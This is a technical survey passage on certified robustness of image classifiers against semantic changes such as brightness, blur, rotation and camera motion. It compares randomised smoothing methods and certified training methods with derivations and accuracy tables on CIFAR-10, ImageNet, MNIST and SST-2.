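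A person looking through a grid of generated pictures will soon notice when a label no longer fits, such as when a 6 has become a 9 or fog has completely hidden a sign. Rare failures between the sampled codes are much harder to spot. Hanspal and Lomuscio add a numerical check that measures how far the codes of real intermediate poses lie from the path that the verifier covers.

Variation families defined by a formula also don't match real variations exactly. For example, a photo taken with a tilted camera is never identical to a digitally rotated image. But readers can see from the formula what it leaves out, which is much harder to see from a generator's weights.

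Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that even a variation family that matched real-world variation perfectly would not make a system secure. They point out that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that talk of "guaranteed" robustness can lead users to expect more protection than they get. They also argue that users can't tell from a certificate whether an input is adversarial.

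That last problem arises because the verifier builds the perturbation set around a clean image with a known label during testing, but in use can only build it around the image it receives. If an attacker has already pushed that image well into the wrong class, the prediction may be stable over the whole set, and the verifier will then correctly certify it as stable even though it is wrong. An attacker can also make changes outside the family. For example, a certificate for fog and blur gives no protection against a sticker on a road sign.

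## Randomised smoothing over transformation parameters

Randomised smoothing uses the network to classify many random versions of an image, takes a majority vote, and derives a guarantee from how one-sided the vote is. It needs no bounds on what happens inside the network, so it also works for very deep networks. The original method adds separate random noise to each pixel. For a semantic variation, the noise can be added to the variation's parameters instead. For example, the votes could come from 1,000 copies of a photograph at random brightness levels.

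### A certified radius for brightness

Let *f* be any classifier, and draw a brightness shift β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x+\beta) = c\bigr).$$

Suppose *f* answers "cat" with probability *p* when it receives a photograph *x* plus a random brightness shift β centred on 0. If someone brightens the photograph by *b*, *f* receives *x* + *b* + β. The possible pictures are the same as before, and *f* gives the same answer to each, but their frequencies change because the total shift now centres on *b*.

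The vote for "cat" falls furthest if *f* answers "cat" at every level below some cut-off and at none above it. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*. The cut-off is then σΦ⁻¹(*p*), and after the shift "cat" still receives a share of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|b|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as |*b*| < σΦ⁻¹(*p*), which is the certified radius.

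The program has to estimate *p* because its exact value is unknown. If σ is 0.3 and the network classifies 950 of 1,000 random copies as "cat", the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a lower limit of about 0.925 for *p*, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true value is lower. Since Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44, the radius is 0.3 × 1.44 = 0.43, or 110 steps on the brightness scale. At a shift of 0.3, the probability of "cat" is still at least 67%.

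The classifier *f* doesn't have to be robust for the certificate to hold. It can misclassify the photograph at one brightness level in twenty, because the certificate covers only the vote across brightness levels.

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) proved the result for any transformation with one or more parameters that add when the transformation is applied twice.

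### Transformations that compose

The proof uses the fact that a brightness shift of *b* followed by a shift of β equals a single shift of *b* + β. Moving an image by whole pixels has the same property if the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The property fails with black padding, because shifting the image right and then back loses a strip of it.

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur, whose kernel weights follow a bell curve, is resolvable because the squared widths of two blurs add up. A squared width can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution, which gives a larger radius than a normal distribution of the same variance. With mean *μ*, the certificate holds for squared widths up to

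$$\mu \ln \frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

For *μ* = 10 and *p* = 0.99, that is 39.

Combined brightness and contrast changes are also resolvable, although their parameters no longer simply add. This analysis ignores clipping. If a pixel of 0.9 is brightened by 0.2, a real image format stores 1, and darkening it by 0.2 then gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without clipping, which differ slightly from those that most image software produces.

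In TSS, each new combination of transformations needs its own derivation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure. It bounds how fast the vote share can change as the parameters change, then adds up that bound along a path from the original image to the altered one. If the total is too small to bring the share down to one half, the procedure certifies the whole path. For brightness alone, this gives the radius derived above.

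On ImageNet, General Lipschitz certified 46% of images for brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 2% for TSS. It certified only 9% for contrast changes combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels, where the correct class often got less than half the vote. The method can't certify an image in that case.

### Why rotation breaks the argument

Rotated images blend neighbouring pixels, and blending twice is not the same as blending once. Half-pixel shifts show the effect on a single row with the values 0, 1, 0, 0. Each half-pixel shift to the right averages every pixel with its left neighbour:

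- after one shift, the row is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0
- after two shifts, it is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25
- a single shift by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0

The difference between the last two rows is the interpolation error, which has a Euclidean length of 0.61. Similarly, rotating a photograph twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly blurrier picture than rotating it once by 30 degrees. The smoothed classifier therefore takes a majority vote over different pictures after an attacker rotates the image, and the proof no longer applies.

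Fischer and colleagues first tried ignoring the error. They rotated each CIFAR-10 image by whichever of 100 random angles, up to 30 degrees, most hurt an unsmoothed network, and that network's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. The vote over random rotations still classified 85% of the images correctly. The test was easier for the vote because the angles were chosen against the unsmoothed network, and the 85% is not certified.

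### Bounding the interpolation error

To get a certificate, Fischer and colleagues bound the length of the interpolation error by a number *E* and use a second layer of smoothing to make each vote robust to errors up to that size. For each randomly rotated copy, an inner classifier adds pixel noise thousands of times and takes its own vote. If the inner vote is certified for all pixel changes of length up to *E*, it is the same for the twice-rotated picture as for the once-rotated one, so the outer proof holds.

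Because the sampling is nested, with 200 rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, one CIFAR-10 image takes three million runs of the network and nearly six minutes. Fischer and colleagues certified 25% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, using a bound *E* that they estimated from the training images and expect to hold for 99% of new ones.

On ImageNet they certified between 6% and 16%, depending on how they estimated *E*. They could not compute the worst interpolation error for such large images, so they took the largest error over ten random angles. The ImageNet certificates therefore cover only random attacks.

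One of their methods, IndivSPT, also handles images that may have been altered before the classifier receives them. For pixel perturbations, if the received image lies within a given distance of the original, a ball of that radius around the received image contains the original. But rotating a received image back does not restore the original. IndivSPT therefore uses interval arithmetic to enclose every original that could have produced the received image, and computes *E* from that set. For 81% of MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees, it certified that the classification matched that of the unknown original.

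### Covering the range of angles

TSS handles rotation without adding any noise to the angle. Li and colleagues smooth the classifier with ordinary pixel noise, rotate the image to *N* evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α<sub>N</sub>, and compute a pixel radius at each one. The whole range is certified if every rotated image lies close enough to one of the samples:

$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_i \,\|P(x,\alpha) - P(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 \;<\; \sigma \min_i \Phi^{-1}(p_i),$$

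where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the lower limit on the correct class's vote share at angle α<sub>i</sub>. This is parameter splitting again, with a smoothing certificate for each piece instead of interval bounds.

The left-hand side doesn't involve the classifier, so the program needs votes only at the sampled angles. To bound the left-hand side, it measures the distance at many finer steps between each pair of neighbouring sampled angles, and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the distance can grow between steps. On CIFAR-10, computing this bound with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer steps between neighbours took less than two seconds.

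The angles have to be very close together. With σ = 0.5 and a lowest vote share of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.42. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, shifts each value by about a quarter of one brightness step.

### A surrogate for transformations without a formula

Zoom blur and pixelation are not resolvable, and deriving a separate error bound for each would be laborious. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train an image-to-image network to imitate the transformation, in the form

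$$P(x,\theta) \approx H\bigl(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\bigr).$$

The parameters and the image enter through separate encoders, and their codes are added. GSmooth puts noise of size σ₁ on the parameters and further noise of size σ₂ on the summed code. When *F*₁ is linear, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{M}, \qquad M = \max \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{D^2}{\sigma_2^2}} .$$

*D* measures how far the transformation is from composing the way brightness changes do. If *D* is zero, the formula reduces to σ₁Φ⁻¹(*p*). With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and *D* = 0.1, *M* rises from 2 to 2.24, so the radius shrinks by about a tenth.

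The surrogate is an imperfect copy, but Hao and colleagues prove that an imitation error of at most *e* shrinks the radius by at most a factor of 1 − *Ae*, where the constant *A* doesn't depend on the classifier. The certificate is valid only if *e* and *M* are true maxima, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 44.6% of images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. None of the earlier methods it was compared with could certify these changes.

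### Training for the vote

A vote is one-sided only if the base classifier usually recognises the randomly altered copies. The standard recipe is to train on images altered with parameters from the smoothing distribution, and to add a consistency term that penalises disagreement between copies of the same image. For *k* copies with parameters θ<sub>i</sub>, a typical loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Bigl[ L\bigl(m(P(x,\theta_i))\bigr) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar p \,\|\, p_i\bigr) \Bigr],$$

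where *p<sub>i</sub>* now stands for the class probabilities that the network predicts for copy *i*, and *p̄* is their average. When TSS uses pixel noise for rotation, the copies carry that noise too.

This loss is an average over random draws, whereas a certified loss is an upper bound on the worst loss in the set. The average can be low even if the network fails badly at a few settings, but such failures don't change the result of the vote as long as they are rare. Certified Geometric Training adds a term with interval bounds to a loss of this kind.

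Training does not limit the network's depth because it does not have to compute bounds. Korzh and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ImageNet networks for two epochs, which took 3 to 18 hours on one graphics card.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from Korzh and colleagues, who ran TSS and General Lipschitz side by side. Their settings, including the range of blur, differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the two figures in that column can be compared with each other but not with those in the other columns.

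| Dataset and variation family | TSS | GSmooth | TSS / General Lipschitz, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 70.6 | 65.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±30° | 63.6 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10: brightness | 87.0 | – | 86.6 / 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10: brightness and contrast | 82.4 | 82.5 | 83.4 / 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10: Gaussian blur | 63.6 | 67.4 | 75.4 / 74.2 |
| ImageNet: rotation ±30° | 30.4 | – | – |
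| ImageNet: brightness ±0.4 | 70.0 | – | 68 / 69 |
| ImageNet: brightness and contrast | 61.4 | – | 59 / 62 |
| ImageNet: Gaussian blur | 51.6 | – | 59 / 59 |

Li et al. and Korzh et al. each tested 500 images, so most entries have a margin of error of about four percentage points. This makes the methods hard to tell apart on the simple transformation families. General Lipschitz has no entry for rotation because it covers only resolvable transformations.

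On ImageNet, smoothing for brightness certificates lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 74.4% for an undefended network to 72.2%. The smoothed network has a certified accuracy of 70.0% under brightness changes that reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 18.4%.

TSS does much worse on rotation because it has to use pixel noise, which hides detail. Clean accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.2%. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed network scored 37.8% and the undefended network 37.0%, so TSS provides a proof but almost no improvement in measured robustness.

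The share of images certified depends heavily on the amount of noise. TSS certified 9.8% of ImageNet images for rotation with σ = 0.25, 30.4% with σ = 0.5 and 20.0% with σ = 1.0. More noise enlarges the certified radius for a given vote but makes the vote less one-sided, and the best noise level differs between images.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary from image to image. One smoothed classifier chooses σ, and a second uses it to classify. The certificate holds only within the radius where both votes are stable, since a different σ would change the second vote. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 was 17.1% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The paper tests only pixel perturbations. TSS certifies rotations through pixel radii, so it might benefit as well, but the choice of σ would have to be stable around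 every sampled angle.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Camera movements along one line compose exactly, since 3 centimetres forward and then 4 more make 7. But a single photograph doesn't show what the camera would see from another position. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) combines smoothing over camera motion with MetaRoom, a dataset that includes a dense three-dimensional point cloud of a whole room. The certified accuracy was 81.7% for movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the scene. The experiments also used a camera mounted on a real robot arm.

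Randomised smoothing presumably requires a map to cover a scene with depth, because the vote includes views from positions where the camera has never been.

### Can a sampled guarantee be safe enough?

Yang and colleagues object that ten false certificates would be expected in 10,000 images, which is a problem for safety-critical uses. But users can choose a lower failure rate. In the brightness example, lowering the permitted failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.43 to 0.40 for the same 950 votes out of 1,000. With ten times as many samples and the same share of votes, the radius at one in a million is 0.46. Ten is also an upper limit on the expected number of false certificates, because an overestimated vote share can produce one only if the true share is too low to support the certificate.

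The reply therefore holds on the frequency of failures. Deterministic certificates can also be wrong because of software bugs or rounding errors, and they come with no stated probability of being wrong.

Other parts of the objection are harder to answer. The stated probability covers only the random sampling in the vote. If an error bound holds for only 99% of images, or a surrogate network approximates a blur less accurately than its tests suggested, taking more samples won't help. The certificate also describes an ideal vote with infinitely many samples, which a deployed system can only approximate. Each new prediction therefore has a small chance of differing from the certified answer, unless the system abstains when the vote is close. A deterministic certificate applies to a network that gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding.

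The number of samples also limits the radius. Li and colleagues used 100,000 samples to certify shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on *p* at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.81σ. With σ = 20 pixels, the maximum radius is 76 pixels, which is too small for a 100-pixel shift, and TSS certified no images. With σ = 30 pixels, the maximum is 114 pixels, and TSS certified 50.0% of images.

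### The cost of each prediction

A smoothed network classifies each image by a vote over many runs, while an ordinary network needs only one run. At 1,000 runs per frame, a camera with 30 frames per second requires 30,000 runs a second. Fischer and colleagues measured 5.43 seconds per ImageNet picture for a vote over 1,000 random rotations, with most of that time spent producing the rotated copies.

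Certification often takes longer than prediction. TSS took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. General Lipschitz took about 2.7 seconds per image for brightness and contrast, using 1,000 samples, after a one-off calculation that took 170 seconds.

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) avoids the repeated votes by certifying the original network, which then classifies in a single run. The guarantee is weaker because it only bounds the probability that a randomly drawn variation changes the prediction, so some particular variation may still change it.

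Let *Z* be the largest change in any class probability when a random variation alters the image, and *d* half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the original. The prediction can change only if *Z* reaches *d*, and for any *t* > 0,

$$\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{tZ}\bigr]}{e^{td}} .$$

CC-Cert estimates the right-hand side from 30 batches of 200 random variations and keeps the largest of the 30 results as a precaution. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 64.6% of images with a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Counting failures directly would take billions of runs to establish a probability that low.

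CC-Cert computes its bound from 6,000 runs by assuming that *e<sup>tZ</sup>* doesn't vary too widely around its average. A rare but severe failure would violate that assumption and could be absent from the samples. If the network fails on one variation in a million, 6,000 random draws will miss the failure 99.4% of the time, and the computed bound may be far below the true probability of failure.

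## Pixel-space and semantic training compared

A certificate covers a variation only if its perturbation set contains that variation. A variation family lies inside a pixel box when no setting of its parameters moves any pixel value by more than ε:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \max_k\; |P(x,\theta)_k - x_k| \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

A brightness shift of 0.1 changes every pixel value by 25.5/255, except where clipping at black or white limits the change. That is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255, so a certificate for a box of that radius doesn't cover it. The box does cover brightness shifts of up to 0.031. It also covers contrast changes of up to 3%, because a contrast change of *c* changes a white pixel by *c* and darker pixels by less.

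Rotation exceeds the pixel-perturbation limit sooner. Turning a CIFAR-10 image by one degree shifts the picture by 0.27 pixels at the middle of an edge. A pixel there changes by more than 8/255 if it differs from its neighbour by more than 30 brightness steps, which is common in photographs. A white corner pixel loses 27% of its brightness because it blends with the black area outside the image. Li and colleagues also note that semantic attacks in general usually change pixels too much for pixel certificates to cover, although only a few parameters control the changes.

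A curve of rotated images can't contain a pixel-perturbation box, which has 3,072 dimensions, so a rotation certificate doesn't guarantee anything about an upright picture with slight sensor noise. The proof behind the certificate does cover a little noise, because the verifier encloses each small range of angles in a box. But for the 10-degree rotations in Certified Geometric Training (CGT), even the widest side of such a box is typically about 4% of one brightness step.

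### Many thin boxes instead of one thick one

Semantic changes are larger than the usual pixel perturbations, but they can be easier to train for. Ignoring clipping, the smallest box around all brightness shifts of up to 0.1 is the pixel ball of radius 25.5/255. Certifying that whole ball would be far harder than certifying a ball of the usual size, and De Palma notes that training for even the usual radii still greatly reduces clean accuracy.

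Parameter splitting avoids the large ball. If the verifier splits the brightness range into 100 equal pieces, each piece fits in a box of radius 0.255/255 around a brighter or darker copy of the image. The network then has to pass 100 checks, each with a radius 31 times smaller than 8/255.

This shortcut doesn't work for a pixel ball, because halving the range of every pixel value would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, a number with 925 digits. Brightness needs only 100 boxes because they leave out nearly all of the large ball, including every strong noise pattern.

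A classifier with a single linear layer shows what this means for the weights. Let the margin on the original image be 1, and let a change in the pixels alter it by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3072} w_k\,(x'_k - x_k),$$

where half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. A uniform change in brightness cancels out in this sum, so the true margin is 1 at every brightness level.

| Set to certify | True smallest margin | Lowest IBP bound |
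|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.1, one piece | 1 | −2.07 |
| Brightness ±0.1, 100 pieces | 1 | 0.97 |
| Pixel box, ε = 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel box, ε = 25.5/255 | −2.07 | −2.07 |

The negative bound for brightness comes from the relaxation, and splitting the brightness range into four pieces is enough to make it positive. Splitting can't fix the bound for the larger pixel box, because the classifier does misclassify some images in that box. To certify it, training would have to cut the weights to less than a third of their size, which would also weaken the classifier's response to real differences between images.

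Some variation families need no splitting. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) reports certified training on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The variation family allows up to six words to change to listed synonyms. An ordinary Transformer classified 82.0% of the unmodified sentences correctly. After certified training, clean accuracy averaged 78.5% and certified accuracy 77.4%, so nearly all correct classifications were also certified. The gap of about one point is very small, even though the task is easier than CIFAR-10 because guessing between two labels is right about half the time.

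The method replaces IBP's final bound with a linear one that has a separate term for each word, so it can account for a limit on the number of replacements. Suppose the lower bound on the margin is 0.9 for the original sentence, and replacing each of four words could reduce it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If only two words may change, the linear bound is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. IBP can't account for this limit, so its bound allows all four replacements and is −0.2.

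On the ordinary Transformer, IBP certified 0.6% of the sentences. Linear bounds throughout the network certified 65.0% for one replacement and 38.7% for six, without certified training.

### How extra parameters thicken the boxes

The advantage shrinks as a family gains parameters, because they have to share the available checks. With *K* checks and *d* parameters, each parameter's range gets only *K*<sup>1/d</sup> pieces. Suppose each parameter can move a pixel value by up to 0.1, and the effects add up. The box around one piece then has radius

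$$r = \frac{0.1\,d}{K^{1/d}} .$$

| Parameters | Box radius with 100 checks | Box radius with 1,000,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26/255 | 0.00003/255 |
| 2 | 5.1/255 | 0.05/255 |
| 3 | 16.5/255 | 0.77/255 |
| 5 | 50.8/255 | 8.0/255 |

With five semantic parameters and a million checks per image, each check covers a box of pixel values as wide as the usual pixel-perturbation ball. The network therefore has to be as insensitive to noise as a pixel-trained one, but around a million points per image instead of one.

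In practice, parameters differ in their effects, so developers usually use most of the checks for rotation and scaling. Even so, adding parameters quickly widened CGT's pieces. For rotation alone on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues certified pieces 0.0002 degrees wide. When they added scaling, contrast and brightness, the rotation pieces became 25 times as wide, even though they used more than six times as many checks and a rotation range a tenth as large.

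*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) gives another example of the growth in queries. Its MNIST tests divide rotation of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1% into four to ten pieces each, which means 64 to 1,000 queries per image. Even with ten pieces per parameter, a single contrast piece moves a white pixel by up to 0.01 either way.

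That paper examines the idea that a verifier could save work by reusing one proof for several neighbouring pieces. Reuse succeeded more often in the later layers than in the earlier ones. That probably limits the savings, since the verifier has done much of its work by the time it reaches the later layers.

### Pixel-trained networks on rotations and shifts

The containment argument concerns what a certificate guarantees. A pixel-trained network may still turn out to be robust to rotation when a verifier checks it separately. Yang and colleagues tested this with three alternatives to CGT. All three trained on randomly shifted or rotated images:

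- The first used no other protection.
- The second added adversarial training in a pixel box around each transformed image.
- The third applied the IBP loss to the same kind of box.

The box had a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. CGT's own verifier, the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), certified all the networks.

| Training | MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels: clean / certified (%) | CIFAR-10, rotation ±10°: clean / certified (%) |
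|---|---|---|
| CGT | 99.2 / 89.8 | 80.5 / 63.2 |
| IBP, pixel box | 98.5 / 82.6 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| Adversarial, pixel box | 99.4 / 0 | 76.7 / 38.8 |
| Random transformations only | 99.4 / 0 | 83.7 / 0.04 |

Pixel-box IBP comes fairly close to CGT in certified accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is 17 points behind, mainly because it classifies fewer unmodified images correctly. It certifies 75% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 79% for CGT.

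The choice of radius probably explains much of that loss. A box with ε = 2/255 is about 18 times as wide as the widest pixel interval in CGT's typical training slice for CIFAR-10 rotations. The IBP network therefore had to withstand far more noise than its rotation certificate required. Yang and colleagues tried only one radius per dataset, so a much smaller box around each rotated image might have come close to CGT. Their results support matching the box to the variation, but they don't separate the benefit of the box's shape from that of its size.

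Using FGV as the verifier also tilts the comparison towards CGT. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from Balunović and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found that the share of images FGV certified levelled off at 24% for scaling of up to 1% and at 23% for shearing of up to 2%. Super-DeepG, which uses tighter bounds, certified 75% and 69% of the same images. The low scores of adversarially trained networks are therefore partly due to FGV's loose bounds.

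Durand and colleagues found that, even with tighter bounds, the pixel-trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the verification competitions were less robust to four of six camera movements than to the competitions' pixel perturbations. The exceptions were roll and sideways movement.

### Training on two pixel sets at once

Jiang and colleagues used a method they call CURE to train networks on the usual pixel box and an l2 ball together, then certified the networks against geometric changes. Neither the box nor the ball they chose contains the other.

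For the pixel box they use SABR, which runs IBP on a small box around an attacked image. For the l2 ball they follow a similar recipe:

1. Attack the image using l2 gradient steps.
2. Clip the result to a box slightly smaller than the ball's radius.
3. Run IBP on a tiny box around the clipped image and put the resulting margins into the loss.

The tiny box is only a hundred-thousandth of the ball's radius, so this second loss is very close to adversarial training. The simplest version, CURE-Joint, averages the two losses:

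$$L_{\text{Joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, L_{\infty} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, L_2 .$$

CURE-Max trains on whichever of the two perturbation sets gives the larger loss. CURE-Scratch starts from CURE-Max and adds a penalty when the margins for the two sets differ too much on images that IBP already certifies. It also mixes in updates from ordinary training where they point in a similar direction to the certified updates.

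The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a box of radius 8/255 and an l2 ball of radius 0.5, again with FGV as the geometric verifier. CGT has a separate network for each family, while every other row describes a single network. Jiang and colleagues certified 1,000 images, and Yang and colleagues certified all 10,000.

| Training | Clean (%) | Rotation ±10° (%) | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% (%) | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 (%) |
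|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box only | 51.8 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| l2 ball only | 78.6 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| CGT | 80.5 / 70.1 / 71.3 | 63.2 | 51.0 | 42.3 |

CURE-Joint averages 34.9% over the three families, compared with 28.1% for the pixel box alone. CURE-Scratch is the best method according to the paper's caption, but it averages only 32.9%. All the CURE networks score well below CGT, which trained for these changes.

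Low clean accuracy again accounts for much of the gap. For rotation with shearing, CURE-Joint certified 81% of the images it classified correctly, and CGT certified 73%. This comparison somewhat favours CURE-Joint, because it classified only half of the images correctly, and those were probably the easier ones.

The network in the l2 row has the best plain-rotation score of the pixel-trained networks, but it scores zero on the two combinations. FGV can cut plain rotation into very thin pieces, but it has to use thicker ones when there are more parameters. Nearly adversarial training seems to make a network certifiable only on very thin boxes, which would explain both results. The adversarially trained network in Yang and colleagues' test fits this explanation, with 38.8% for rotation on CIFAR-10 and zero for MNIST shifts, where the pieces are much thicker.

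Jiang and colleagues suggest that bounded pixel perturbations can approximate many other changes, so robustness to these perturbations is a basis for robustness to the other changes. As evidence, they report that CURE-Scratch's output bounds overlap more with those of CGT networks than do the bounds of a network trained on the pixel box alone. For 10-degree rotation, the normalised overlap was 0.277 for CURE-Scratch and 0.141 for the network trained on the pixel box.

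Milder training could also explain the improvement. CURE-Joint gives half its weight to a nearly adversarial loss, and its certified accuracy for the pixel box drops from 36.3% to 23.9%. Training on the pixel box alone with a smaller radius might have improved the geometric scores as much, but the CIFAR-10 geometric results cover only networks trained at 8/255.

On MNIST, the benefit of semantic training depended on how far the images moved. For tiny amounts of shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness combined, the network trained only on the pixel box certified 95.6%, compared with 96.3% for CGT. For shifts of up to two pixels, it certified only 20.9%, compared with 24.3% for CURE-Scratch and 89.8% for CGT. The pixel-box IBP network from Yang and colleagues, which was trained on boxes around shifted images, reached 82.6% on those shifts. The two experiments differ in other settings,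 including the radius, but a gap this large suggests that a network needs to be trained on shifted images to become certifiable on them.

### Geometrically trained networks on pixel noise

Jiang and colleagues also tried the reverse, certifying CGT's CIFAR-10 networks for a pixel box with ε = 2/255.

| Training | Certified for ε = 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|
| CGT: rotation ±10° | 1.6 |
| CGT: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 32.2 |
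| CGT: scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 33.2 |
| SABR: pixel box | 60.3 |
| CURE-Scratch: pixel box and l2 ball | 61.2 |

The thickness of the training boxes explains this pattern well. CGT's training boxes for 10-degree rotation were far thinner than the test box, which is 0.016 wide. For rotation with shearing, the widest side of the training boxes averaged 0.028, although most pixels had narrower intervals. Because of these loose bounds, the network trained on rotation with shearing was also trained on some pixel noise, while the network trained on rotation alone saw almost none.

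Jiang and colleagues also list scores for the l2 ball and a third pixel set. These scores are identical for all three CGT networks, which looks like a copying error.

### Tiny-ImageNet

Yang and colleagues cite 21.6% clean and 12.7% certified accuracy for pixel training at ε = 1/255 as context for CGT's Tiny-ImageNet scores. Both figures come from the 2020 work that also covered synonyms. When Cohen and colleagues reran FGV on CGT's seven-layer networks, every score was higher than the cited pair.

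| Perturbation set | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CGT, shearing ±2% | 27.3 | 18.7 |
| CGT, scaling ±2% | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| CGT, rotation ±5° | 26.0 | 13.1 |
| Pixel box, ε = 1/255 (2020) | 21.6 | 12.7 |

The comparison isn't like for like, because there is no basis for treating a 2% shear as equivalent to a pixel change of ε = 1/255. A wider shear or a smaller ε could reverse the order even if the training methods stayed the same.

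A WideResNet trained the same way in the same paper did better than the cited network, with 27.8% clean and 15.9% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is higher than CGT's for scaling and rotation, but lower than CGT's 18.7% for shearing.

Better tuning has since changed the pixel scores by more than the gaps in the table. In the 2020 experiments, plain IBP certified 12.0% with a seven-layer network. The automatic search by Kaulen and colleagues raised this to 21.6% in 2026, and MTL-IBP reached 30.7%. No one has published a similar search for CGT, so its scores reflect much less tuning. A fair test would use the same network and tuning effort for both kinds of training, and certify every network on both kinds of set.

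### The sets side by side

The table uses CIFAR-10 for the image families and SST-2 for synonyms. Percentages in the last column are clean and certified accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Set | Dimensions | Relaxation of the set | Cost of certification | Coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box, ε = 8/255 | 3,072 | None needed, since the set is already a box | One set per image, but branch and bound can take minutes | All noise up to 8 brightness steps and brightness shifts up to 0.031, but few rotations | About 54% / 35% for the best recent methods |
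| Pixel box and l2 ball (CURE-Joint) | 3,072 | Small boxes around attacked images, in training only | Two sets per image | Noise in either set | 51.3% clean; certifies 35.0% for rotation ±10° in Jiang and colleagues |
| Brightness ±0.1 | 1 | One thin box per piece | 100 checks at radius 0.255/255 | Uniform shifts without noise | CGT tests brightness only in combinations, up to ±0.01 |
| Rotation ±10° | 1 | One very thin box per piece | 100,000 checks, about half a second | Digitally rotated copies without noise | 80.5% / 63.2% in Yang and colleagues; 1.6% certified for pixel noise of 2/255 |
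| Scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 4 | One thicker box per piece | 640,000 checks, about 3 seconds | Combinations of very small changes | 71.3% / 42.3% in Yang and colleagues; 33.2% certified for pixel noise of 2/255 |
| Up to six synonyms | One choice per word | Linear bounds that count replacements | No splitting | Listed synonyms only | 78.5% / 77.4% in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* |

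## What certified training costs in clean accuracy and scale

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of the seven-layer CNN7 network by under three points, and certified training with MTL-IBP lowers it by about nine more. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training lowers it by about 13 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by about 24 more.

These steps separate what is lost by resisting attacks from what is lost by making that resistance provable, but only roughly, because a network that withstands an attack may be less robust than a certified one.

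Part of the loss in clean accuracy can come from a conflict between the required robustness and the labels. The rest comes from the bounds, either because training penalises their looseness or because networks with tight bounds can't represent the function the task needs.

### When robustness conflicts with the labels

A classifier can reach high accuracy by adding up many weak features, but an attacker can disturb all of them at once. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 90% of the time. Each of another 3,000 weak features equals 0.05 times the label plus independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.7% of the time.

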